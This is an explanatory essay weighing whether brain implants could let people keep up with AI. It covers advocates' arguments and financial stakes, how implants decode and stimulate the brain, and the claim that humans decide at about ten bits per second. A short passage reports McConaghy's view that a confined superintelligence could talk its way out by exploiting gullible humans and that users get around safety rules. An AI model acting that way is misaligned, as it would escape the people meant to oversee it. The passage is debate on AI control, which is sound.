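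Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and later joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence, said on the *Shawn Ryan Show* in 2025 that he wanted to wait to have children until Neuralink or a similar implant worked. Young brains adapt most easily, so he expects children who grow up with an implant to use it in ways that no adult could learn. If he is right, most of the people now making decisions about AI would benefit least, and a child who got an implant at birth in 2030 would not be old enough to vote until 2048.

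Musk also promises to give people more than ordinary human abilities, although he would start with medical uses. He says an implant always carries some risk, so it makes sense to start with the people who have the most to gain. But he wants paralysed patients to communicate faster than healthy people do, and he expects Neuralink's device for blind people to eventually let them see in ultraviolet or radar. However, seeing in radar would not obviously help anyone keep up with an AI that could be connected to every radar station on Earth.

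The remaining goal, keeping AI acting on human wishes, bears most directly on whether people keep their influence. Musk argues that people's slow output weakens the link between AI and what he calls the collective human will. He compares this to sincerely wanting to make a houseplant happy when the plant communicates very little. He says a faster link may help with AI safety, but he explicitly declines to call it a panacea.

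The houseplant example assumes an owner who already wants to please the plant. A faster link would give a willing AI better information about what people want, but it would not make an unwilling AI care what they want.

McConaghy's answer is to connect the AI to a person while it is still weak and let the two grow together. He compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to favour the ones rated highly. In his version, the feedback would come continuously from one person's brain. He wants the connection to be as fast as possible, partly because a powerful AI half that received little feedback could drift from its owner's goals.

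Buterin similarly argues that if people give feedback at each step of a decision, they have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is less likely to do something they would hate. But waiting for that feedback slows the work down. An AI that needs a millisecond per decision could finish a plan involving 10,000 decisions in ten seconds. If a person considered each decision for two seconds, the plan would take more than five and a half hours, however fast the link is. The person could approve only the few largest decisions, but would then be handing over most of the planning.

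Even a perfect brain-computer interface would tie only the connected AI to a human. A company could run the same model without a human attached, and would have a reason to do so if the human slowed the model down.

### Why advocates reject the alternatives

Several advocates favour merging with AI because they reject the alternatives. Buterin argues this way in *My techno-optimism*, an essay replying to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). One alternative he considers is to let a single organisation build superintelligence and govern it well, but he doubts that people would trust anyone with that much power. In each of nine small polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. His respondents were not a random sample, but the result was the same whichever group he named.

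Another alternative is to have many competing AIs that keep one another in check. Buterin thinks, based on his experience with Ethereum, that such a balance would not last on its own. Ethereum's developers reduced the share of one dominant program from over 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate effort. If the strongest AI could improve itself, it might pull ahead before anyone could restore the balance. Even if the balance held, he says, people would still end up as the AIs' pets.

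He also thinks somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government monitors everyone who has a powerful computer. People using handheld tools could not match a mind that thought a thousand times faster, so he wants people and computers to cooperate much more closely. Interfaces would come first, then biological improvements to the brain, and perhaps eventually uploading, which means running a mind on a computer. He accepts that a device that can read and write thoughts is dangerous, so he would like a security-conscious open-source movement to lead the work.

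Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, so humanity will probably take the risk, and people will then need some fusion with machines to keep a grasp on the world.

McConaghy rules out more options. He argues that confining a superintelligence would fail because humans are gullible and it could talk its way out. Safety rules added to a finished model would fail because users keep finding ways around them. A slowdown would fail if even one country or company refused to join. That leaves what he calls a competitive substrate, which would give people access to hardware as good as the AI's.

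The other options have flaws, but that doesn't mean interfaces would work. If nobody can slow AI down, interfaces have to be ready before superintelligence arrives, and McConaghy himself says they are behind. In early 2024 he thought superintelligence might be only three to ten years away. In that time, developers would have to solve the engineering problems, get regulators' approval and persuade at least millions of people to accept the devices. A slowdown would make his plan much easier to carry out, so he has a strong reason to hope that one is possible after all.

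Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had argued for merging with AI on different grounds in *The Merge* (2017). He wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that it would be better to have one team whose members all care about each other. Otherwise, humans may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

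His argument doesn't depend on bandwidth, and it barely depends on implants. He allows that the merge might involve electrodes in the brain or just everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thinks it had already begun by 2017, since phones were directing what people did and social media feeds were determining how they felt. These are odd examples in favour of merging, because in both the machine is influencing the person. Merging with AI wouldn't necessarily end conflict either, since humans are one species and still fight wars.

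Altman has since sounded calmer. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with the 2017 essay.

### Who sells the implants and the AI

Altman now has a financial interest in merging. Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface developer he co-founded, announced itself on 15 January 2026. OpenAI stresses that he is taking part in a personal capacity. His co-founders include the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. The company raised about $250 million in its first funding round. OpenAI invested, and Bain Capital and the video game billionaire Gabe Newell reportedly did too, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

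AI News, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI made the largest single investment in a round that valued Merge Labs at $850 million. OpenAI was funding a startup partly owned by its own chief executive, and Padmanabhan (2026), in *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*, describes an "increasingly circular web of deals" around the company. OpenAI also plans to develop AI models with Merge Labs.

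Musk is in a similar position. He warns that AI will leave people behind, sells implants as part of the answer, and founded xAI, which builds AI. In the 2024 interview he said that to win in AI, a company needs the most powerful training computers and has to increase their power faster than everyone else. Both men would profit if customers believed they needed an implant to keep up with the AI that both men sell.

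This is a reason to check their forecasts against other evidence, but it doesn't refute the argument. Licklider wasn't selling implants when he made his version of it, and Neuralink's first customers want to use a computer again, whatever happens with superintelligence.

The commercial case is also much easier to make than the case about influence. In its announcement, OpenAI promises a more natural way to use AI and greater human ability, and doesn't mention superintelligence or obsolescence. Merge Labs could keep that promise and make a lot of money without giving its customers any control over AI systems that other people run.

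## How brain implants work and how fast they are

To help people keep up with AI, an implant would need to carry information both into and out of the brain. Neuralink's N1 implant only reads from the brain, as ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* points out. In its first trials, the N1 recorded activity in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand and arm while a paralysed person tried to move. Most other implants for communication also read attempted movements. Researchers can ask someone to try to bend a finger and see which neurons respond, but nobody knows which pattern of neural activity corresponds to an opinion about taxes.

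### From a neuron to a sentence

Neurons signal to each other with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode inside the brain can detect spikes from the few neurons closest to it. One of those neurons might fire 10 times a second while a person rests and 40 times a second while they try to curl their right index finger. It might also speed up for several other movements, so the pattern across hundreds of electrodes is a much better guide to the intended movement than a single neuron is.

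A decoder is software that learns to match these patterns to movements. During training, the participant follows on-screen prompts to attempt specific movements while a computer records the spikes. After enough examples, the decoder can estimate the attempted movement from the spikes alone.

BrainGate, a group of universities and hospitals that has tested implants since 2004, built a typing system this way. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* reports that participants see an ordinary keyboard layout in which each letter corresponds to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). They attempt the finger movement, and the decoder turns it into a letter. Calibrating the system took as few as 30 practice sentences.

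Speech implants record from the brain area that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. Their decoders usually convert these signals into phonemes, the few dozen distinct sounds that make up English words.

A language model then corrects the result. If someone tries to say "I ate a pear", the decoder might favour "bear" by 3 to 2, because the lips move in almost the same way for *p* and *b*. But a language model might give "pear" 20 times the probability of "bear" after "I ate a". Multiplying these odds gives 40 to 3 for "pear", or a probability of about 93%. The system in *A Lost Voice Regained* does this with whole sentences, generating the 100 most likely candidates and then ranking them partly by the probability a large language model assigns to each.

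This makes the text far more accurate, but it also biases it towards what people usually say, so a user would have trouble reporting something unusual.

Some newer systems turn brain signals directly into sound, without first producing text. In November 2026, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported a delay of only 10 milliseconds for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. According to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), a reanalysis found that 94% of words were intelligible, though outside experts still want to see tests in real time. A woman with ALS who had trained as a singer used a similar system to sing a scale. Systems this fast can convey pitch and emphasis, but they speak each word too soon to correct it using the rest of the sentence.

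All of these decoders gradually become less accurate because electrodes shift slightly and neurons change how they respond. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, BrainGate researcher Daniel Rubin compares the implant to an instrument that needs tuning every day. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating theirs. The company then trained software on 50,000 hours of recordings to find stable patterns in the changing signals. According to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), some participants now need only ten minutes a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its calibration. Pooling recordings from several people has not yet improved live performance, so each user still needs a decoder fitted to their own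 brain.

Implants decode inner speech, in which people imagine saying words without trying to move, much less accurately than attempted speech. Willett (2025), a neuroscientist who helped develop several of these systems, gives an error rate of 29% for inner speech with a vocabulary of only 50 words. An earlier participant who tried to speak aloud had an error rate of 9.1% with a vocabulary of the same size. Willett's group has also tested a password that users think to turn on inner speech decoding, since few people would want a device to broadcast everything they say to themselves.

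### Where the sensors go

Developers disagree about where to put the sensors. Getting closer to the neurons gives a clearer signal but generally means more surgery.

| Position | What the sensor picks up | What the patient goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the cortex (Neuralink, BrainGate, Paradromics) | Spikes from individual neurons | Surgeons open the skull and electrodes pierce the brain |
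| On the cortex (Precision Neuroscience) | The combined activity of many neurons | Surgeons open the skull, but a thin film rests on the brain without piercing it |
| In a blood vessel (Synchron) | Fainter combined activity, through the vessel wall | Doctors guide a device through a vein and leave it there, with the skull closed |
| Outside the head, by ultrasound (Bridge Neurotech) | Changes in blood flow that follow neural activity | No surgery |

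Combined activity is less informative because signals from different neurons can cancel each other out. If one group fires more for *p* than for *b* and its neighbours do the opposite, a sensor that adds their activity together may show no difference between the two sounds.

Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues estimate in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* that electrodes on the brain's surface can deliver about 10 bits per second and electrodes in blood vessels about 1. They work for Paradromics, which makes electrodes that go inside the cortex, so they have an interest in low figures for rival designs. Still, the estimates roughly match the devices' results so far. РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink* describes Synchron's implant, which sits in a blood vessel, as safer than Neuralink's but mostly limited to simple choices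 and clicks. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, did considerably better with surface electrodes, decoding speech at 78 words a minute, though with many errors.

Precision calls its film minimally invasive. ALS News Today's *ALS Nexus 2026* (2026) reports that the company's researchers presented the film as a way for people with ALS to control devices without their hands. A patient might reasonably prefer a slower implant that leaves brain tissue intact, particularly if they only want to send messages and turn on the lights.

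Electrodes inside the cortex can also come loose. Most of the threads in Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, pulled out of position, leaving about 15% of his electrodes working. The second participant had about 40% working. Neuralink says it has since changed its methods, and that signals improved in 18 of the 20 people who came after Arbaugh, according to Tesla Mag.

Neuralink's surgeons used to cut the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, to reach the cortex. In May 2026 a team in Toronto pushed the threads through it for the first time, which the company expects to be faster and less traumatic, according to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*. Many research implants connect through the skin, which can let in infection and keeps the patient attached to a cable. Neuralink and Paradromics have put all the hardware under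 the skin and send the data wirelessly.

Ultrasound would avoid all of this. Bridge Neurotech plans a wearable ultrasound device, and Merge Labs is also developing an ultrasound interface. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge is recruiting healthy adults for its first human study. Bridge has not published any speeds. The blood flow that ultrasound tracks takes a second or more to respond to neural activity, so ultrasound seems poorly suited to following speech sound by sound. The skull also distorts sound waves, which may be why the study welcomes people who have had part of their skull replaced with certain plastics.

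Methods that don't require surgery are improving but remain inaccurate. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2, which decodes what people type from brain activity recorded outside the head, gets 39% of words wrong.

### What a click is worth

Laboratories usually test cursor control with a grid of squares. In Neuralink's version, called Webgrid, the computer highlights one square and the participant has to move the cursor there and click. The score is

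*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × max(*S*c − *S*i, 0) / *t*

where *B* is bits per second, *N* is the number of squares, *S*c and *S*i are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. The formula comes from research on typing with a cursor, in which one key deletes mistakes. This explains the *N* − 1. It is also why each wrong selection cancels a right one, since the user has to spend a selection on deleting the error. The "max" only stops the score from going below zero.

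A 35-by-35 grid has 1,225 squares, and log₂(1,224) is about 10.3. Someone who makes 64 correct and 4 incorrect clicks in a minute has 60 net correct clicks, or one a second, and scores 10.3 bits per second. The same clicks on a 30-by-30 grid would score 9.8. Each correct click scores more on a finer grid, but the squares are harder to hit.

Cursor control, measured in bits per second, has improved steadily. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three people with earlier implants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second in 2017. Arbaugh reached 4.61 soon after his operation in 2024 and 9.51 later that year. By January 2026, several of Neuralink's participants were between 8 and 10, the range the company gives for able-bodied people using a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a participant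 called Nick passed 10 in his first week.

On 1 October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, up from 10.39. On the largest grid, this would be 1.1 net correct clicks a second. The company says this is better than most able-bodied people can do, which may be true, but an able-bodied Neuralink employee has scored 17.1. So the implant has given some paralysed people about as much control as a hand on a mouse, which is a remarkable result for them, but it has not yet given anyone more control than a skilled hand.

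Part of the latest improvement may come from a change in what the decoder estimates. A conventional decoder moves the cursor continuously. Neuralink has also demonstrated one that estimates which target the person wants and makes the cursor jump straight to it. This is one way an implant could eventually be faster than a mouse, which has to move the cursor across the space in between.

Musk's hopes for megabits per second are easy to confuse with the rate at which the N1 collects raw data. ElonX reports that the implant collects about 200 megabits per second from its 1,024 electrodes and can send about one megabit per second over Bluetooth. The 200 megabits per second is interface capacity, meaning how much neural signal the device can capture. The record of 11.32 bits per second is an information transfer rate, meaning how much gets through correctly on a task. For each bit that counts towards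 the record, the electrodes collect nearly 18 million bits of raw signal, much of it noise, repetition or activity unrelated to the cursor.

More electrodes increase cursor speed, but the researchers who developed the cursor measure expect each additional electrode to add less than the one before. Arbaugh's score of 9.51 with 15% of his electrodes also suggests that good software can provide fast cursor control with few electrodes. Neuralink plans to go from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000, but this evidence suggests that cursor speed won't triple.

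### Typing and speech

Text needs a different conversion. At one bit per character and five characters to a word, 75 words a minute comes to

75 × 5 × 1 / 60 = 6.25 bits per second.

The table uses this conversion for typing, handwriting and speech, and the grid formula for cursors.

| Date | Device and task | Participants | Speed | Errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Earlier implants, cursor | 3 | | | 1.4 to 3.7 (grid) |
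| 2021 | BrainGate, imagined handwriting | 1 | 18 words a minute | About 6% of characters, before correction | 1.5 (text) |
| 2023 | BrainGate, speech | 1 | 62 words a minute | 23.8% of words | 5.2 (text) |
| 2023 | UC San Francisco, speech | 1 | 78 words a minute | 25% of words | 6.5 (text) |
| 2024 | UC Davis, speech | 1 | 32 words a minute | 2.5% of words | 2.6 (text) |
| January 2026 | Neuralink, cursor | Several | | | 8 to just over 10 (grid) |
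| January 2026 | Neuralink, finger typing | Number not given | Up to 40 words a minute | Not given | 3.3 (text) |
| March 2026 | BrainGate, finger typing | 2 | Up to 22 words a minute | 1.6% of words | 1.8 (text) |
| June 2026 | UC Davis, speech at home | 1 | 56 words a minute | Under 1% of words in tests | 4.7 (text) |
| October 2026 | Neuralink, cursor record | 1 | | | 11.3 (grid) |
| October 2026 | Neuralink, speech | 1 | 75 words a minute | 5.8% of words | 6.3 (text) |

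The two kinds of bits are not interchangeable, and BrainGate's typing system shows how much they can differ. Its faster participant typed 110 characters a minute. Ten fingers with three positions each would allow 30 keys, and if the grid formula treats those keys as equally likely, the rate is log₂(29) × 110 / 60, or about 8.9 bits per second. Measured as English text, the same typing carries 1.8 bits per second. Both figures are valid, but because the units differ, Neuralink's 11.3 for a cursor and its 6.3 for speech don't show that the cursor is the better way to talk. Typing with a cursor tends to reach a maximum of around 40 correct characters a minute, or about eight words.

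Some of these speeds also look better than they were because they include wrong words. The San Francisco participant produced 78 words a minute, of which roughly 58 were correct. Neuralink's participant produced 75, of which about 71 were correct, a more impressive result despite the lower raw speed. When a quarter of the words are wrong, many sentences become useless, particularly if the wrong words look plausible.

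Neuralink published its speech result on 28 October, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) adds that the participant reached this speed in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The BrainGate speech system of 2023 had a vocabulary of the same size and about four times the error rate, so the technology has clearly improved. But Neuralink has not specified the task, which matters because copying a sentence from a screen is faster than thinking of one. The result is also limited evidence because it comes from a single participant's first week.

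The best evidence about everyday use comes from Casey Harrell, a man in his forties with ALS. In 2023 a surgeon at UC Davis placed four small arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in his speech motor cortex, according to UC Davis Health (2026). In early tests he managed 32 words a minute. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, sometimes for twelve hours at a stretch. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and 92% of the sentences were at least mostly correct, Nature Asia reports.

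Harrell's nearly two million words would take about 600 hours at 56 words a minute, less than a sixth of the 3,800 hours he had the system in use. He also controlled a cursor with it, and presumably spent many of the other hours reading, listening or deciding what to say. The implant matters enormously to him, but doubling its speed would have saved him about 300 hours.

Musk wrote on 30 October that the output of Neuralink's implant would vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing within a few years. Neuralink's published target is 140 words a minute, a little below the 160 of ordinary conversation, and the October result is about half of that. Present methods would also have trouble going much faster than speech, because a device that decodes attempted speech can go only as fast as the person attempts to speak. To far exceed the fastest speech, an implant would have to read something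 else, such as whole words or ideas before the brain turns them into movements, and the results for inner speech suggest that this is much harder.

### Two hundred bits per second in sheep

The highest reported transfer rate for a brain-computer interface was measured in sheep. Paradromics implanted its 421-electrode device in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. The researchers played rapid sequences of pure tones and trained a neural network to identify each tone from the animals' brain activity. *SONIC*, the company's paper on the method, reports a rate of over 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and over 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds.

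Perkins and colleagues tested two sheep nine to ten months after implantation and found average rates of 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second. The rate was highest with tones of around 10 milliseconds. If the tones played without gaps, the sheep heard about 100 a second. The high rate would come mostly from the number of tones, since each contributed only about two bits, enough to pick one tone out of four.

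The information in this experiment came from tones that the researchers chose and played to the sheep, so the recording rate doesn't show how fast a brain can produce messages. Similarly, a microphone in a concert hall records far more than 200 bits per second, but that rate doesn't measure how much the audience has to say. A person using an implant to communicate has to come up with the message, and many researchers doubt that people can do this at anything like 200 bits per second.

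The Webgrid test has a milder version of the same problem, since the computer also chooses the square. But unlike in the sheep test, the participant has to aim and click, so the score partly measures how fast a person can act deliberately.

The experiment is still a useful test of the hardware, because it shows that 421 electrodes in a small patch of cortex can pick up at least 200 bits per second if that much information is there. The rate rose with the number of electrodes, so it was partly limited by how many there were. A speech implant could use spare capacity to reduce errors or respond faster, and Paradromics argues that two implants with the same number of words per minute can differ greatly in how long the listener has to wait. That matters in conversation, where a two-second pause before each reply is tiring. But the result gives no reason to expect that a person with this implant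 would communicate 20 times faster than Neuralink's record holder.

### Writing into the brain

Implants can also send information into the nervous system, by delivering small pulses of current that make nearby neurons fire. The most successful such device is the cochlear implant, which has restored some hearing to more than a million people. It uses at most about two dozen electrodes, yet many users can follow a telephone call. But few parts of the brain are as conveniently arranged as the inner-ear nerve it stimulates. The fibres of that nerve lie in order of pitch, so engineers can work out roughly where to send each sound.

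Touch is one of the better cases because the cortex has a rough map of the body, so current in the right spot can feel like pressure on a particular finger. In 2021, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh gave a paralysed man a robotic arm that he controlled with one set of electrodes and felt through another. With touch switched on, his typical time for picking up and moving an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10, as he no longer had to judge by eye whether the arm had a firm grip.

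Vision is harder. Current in the visual cortex makes people see spots of light called phosphenes. Switching on many electrodes at once, as a screen does with pixels, tends to merge the spots into a blob. Researchers in Houston got around this in 2020 by stimulating electrodes one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm. Blind volunteers recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. If each shape had been one of eight equally likely ones, it would have carried 3 bits, giving a rate of 86 × 3 / 60, or about 4.3 bits per second. Reading this way would be far slower than reading by eye, since a sighted person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 21 bits per second by the text measure.

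Neuralink is working on Blindsight, an implant for blind people. In 2024, US regulators gave it a designation that speeds up their review, but the company has not published a date for a human trial, according to Tesla Mag.

Writing lags behind reading for several reasons. A decoder can interpret a messy recording by combining many weak clues, but a messy pattern of stimulation produces a messy sensation. Current from one electrode also spreads to many neurons at once, including the fibres of more distant cells, even though these neurons would normally fire at different times and for different reasons. Too much current can damage tissue or cause a seizure, and the pulses can drown out the much weaker signals that nearby electrodes record.

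Finding out what a given pattern does is also slow. When researchers train a decoder, they know which movement they asked for, and a computer can collect thousands of examples in a day. To learn what a pulse feels like, they have to ask the patient. An implant with 1,024 electrodes has 523,776 possible pairs. Testing each pair once, at ten seconds a pair, would take about six months of eight-hour days, and a useful image would need far more than two electrodes at a time. Researchers can reduce the testing by modelling how the spots combine, but they still need the patient to check the model.

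Researchers have brain maps to start from for touch and vision, but no comparable map for the meaning of a sentence or the steps of a proof, so nobody knows which neurons an implant would have to stimulate to make someone understand one. An AI can already present text, speech or pictures to a person whose eyes and ears work. An implant that delivered the same text by stimulating the visual cortex would, at best, convey the same information at much greater risk to the person.

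DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, has suggested the corpus callosum as a natural example of what a full connection might involve. This bundle of fibres joins the two halves of the brain so well that people experience themselves as one mind. ElonX quotes him as saying it has 200 to 300 million fibres. Even the planned implant with 3,000 electrodes would have fewer than one electrode for every 60,000 fibres. The two halves of a brain also grow up together and learn to use each other's signals from before birth, and an adult with an implant would lack that shared development.

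## Whether bandwidth is what holds people back

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) dispute the assumption in Musk's plan that people have far more to say than their thumbs can type. The two neuroscientists, both at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people make deliberate choices at only about ten bits per second, whatever the task. If they are right, talking, fast typing and the best implants already convey information almost as fast as the mind can produce it, and premise 4 is false.

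### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister begin with the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, the first player must have chosen from roughly a million possibilities in a few seconds. That choice amounts to 20 bits, or a rate of ten bits per second at most.

For better measurements they use tasks with a clear standard of success, and count only the differences that matter to the task. A typist who holds down a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 has still typed the same letter. The information in a person's actions is

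*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

where *H*(*A*) is how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do in the next second, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is how uncertain the observer would still be after learning exactly what the task required. Someone holding the manuscript can predict every keystroke of a perfect typist, so the second term is zero and all the uncertainty counts as information. If the typist hits keys at random, the manuscript doesn't help, the two terms are equal, and the typist transmits nothing.

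An expert can copy 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word and one bit per character, that comes to

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Typists depend on English being predictable, and they slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people are far from expert typists. Zimmer (2024), in The New York Times, cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about four bits per second.

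Perhaps fingers are simply slow. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked for feats in which people take in information without having to move much. In 2023 Tommy Cherry inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in about seven more. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so he had to take in 65 bits:

65 / 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second.

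Blindfolded solvers generally spend about as long looking as turning. If their hands were the main limit, the turning should take much longer.

Cherry also had to remember the cube, so memory might have slowed him down. Memory contests make the remembering much harder. In one event, competitors study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes, and the record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second. In another, a champion studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a five-minute wait. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion memorized about 226 bits, at 17.7 bits per second. Having to remember for minutes instead of seconds did not lower the rate.

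| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising ones and zeros | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to a talk in English | About 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
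| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

"About ten" loosely summarizes estimates that run from 5 to 50. Some of the higher estimates are probably too high. The one for reading assumes that the eyes take in seven to nine letters every 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, which would be 340 to 540 words a minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second.

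Other methods give lower numbers. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts cognitive control, the ability to steer thoughts and actions towards a goal, at 3 to 4 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for pointing with a mouse, whereas Neuralink's formula gives mouse users 8 to 10. So the number depends a good deal on the formula. But Musk hopes for a thousandfold increase, and even 50 bits per second is only about four times what someone speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute already produces by the text measure.

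The senses take in far more information than a typist puts out. Zheng and Meister estimate that each colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second. One eye has six million of these cells, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, more than 100 million times the typist's rate. The optic nerve carries less, at most 100 million bits per second by their estimate. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about 10 million, which is still a million times the typist's rate.

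Nobody has a good explanation for why a whole person transmits only about ten bits per second, when a single neuron in the cortex can transmit as much. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and decide, has enough neurons for the brains of 5,000 fruit flies, yet people seem able to follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, though anyone who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that people may think this way because the first nervous systems evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal can only be in one place at a time.

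"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about ten bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around this limit. He also said that nobody knows why the limit exists, which makes it hard to be confident that it is permanent.

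### Movement, experience and speech

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. According to Xie and Alanwar, they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement. That control, they say, occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. For example, someone who trips on a kerb moves both arms, a leg and their trunk in a fraction of a second without choosing to.

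Sauerbrei told Zimmer that including such signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection is a good reason to want a fast connection to a robotic leg, but it gives little support to Musk's plan, because the signals that keep a person upright don't show what that person wants an AI to do.

Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* puts a number on movement. It takes 14 groups of joints, gives each of them ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second:

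14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This would be right if every joint jumped to a random position every tenth of a second. Real joints mostly stay where they were or move together, as hips and knees do in walking, so the 465 bits are an upper limit on what it takes to describe this simplified body. The company, which is developing an implant, gives no measurement of anyone making choices at that rate.

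Its better argument is about experience. In an imagined fairground game, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and the right hoop when a dog appears, so each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, and might get the same score, but would miss the aiming, the feel of the ball and nearly all the fun. Zheng and Meister propose that a computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person, and Paradromics replies that a description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. That seems right, and it justifies much better implants for people who have lost sight or movement, but it has little to do with whether anyone can keep up with AI.

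Angle, who works for Paradromics, concedes this against his own interest in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an earlier version of the company's reply. He writes that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster, and that the findings challenge the idea that people could transcend their limits through implants.

Angle also explains why even a slow mind may need a high-capacity implant. A car's number plate fits in a few dozen bits, but a speed camera takes a detailed photograph to read it, and a camera with eight pixels could not. In the same way, a decoder may need millions of bits of neural recordings to get ten bits of intention right.

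Speech raises a different problem because its measured rate depends on how much the listener knows. The figure of 39 bits per second in the table largely ignores context. Bergey and DeDeo (2024) accounted for it in *From "um" to "yeah"*. A word that the listener expects with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. With no context, "protein" might have a probability of one in a thousand and carry about ten bits. After "People should eat more fish because it provides healthy…", its probability might be one in four, and it would carry only two bits.

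Researchers had a language model predict each word in a large collection of recorded conversations from roughly the previous half-minute of talk. Over about 55,000 stretches of twelve words, the estimated information averaged 4.04 bits per word, or 13.2 bits per second. The true figure could be lower, because people who can see each other's faces may predict better than the model did, or higher, because inattentive listeners may predict worse.

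An AI that knew someone well could learn what they wanted from very few bits, much as a long-married couple can agree with a glance to leave a party. This weakens Musk's complaint that, for an AI, talking to a human would be like talking to a tree.

### From recorded signal to chosen message

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that "bandwidth" lumps together several quantities that need not grow at the same rate. However high a device's interface capacity, only part of the signal it records helps software tell one brain state from another, and only some of those states are things the person means to express and would confirm as their own. Jiang compares this to a funnel, with less getting through at each stage. Neuralink's implant fits this description well, since it collects about 200 million bits per second and yields 11 bits per second on the cursor test.

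Suppose a woman is thinking about how to answer a rude email. A perfect decoder might pick up an insult, a politer version of it, a wish never to hear from the sender again, and a thought about lunch, but she wants to send only one of these. An implant that sent them all would have a higher information rate, but it would probably harm her relationships. A version of this problem already arises in speech decoding, where the words someone is preparing to say have to be separated from words the person is reading silently, imagining or holding back.

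Jiang expects the first improvements in bandwidth to bring large benefits. Better recordings reduce errors, and a system that predicts what someone wants can save them many small selections. After that, the limit becomes the time people need to form and check a message.

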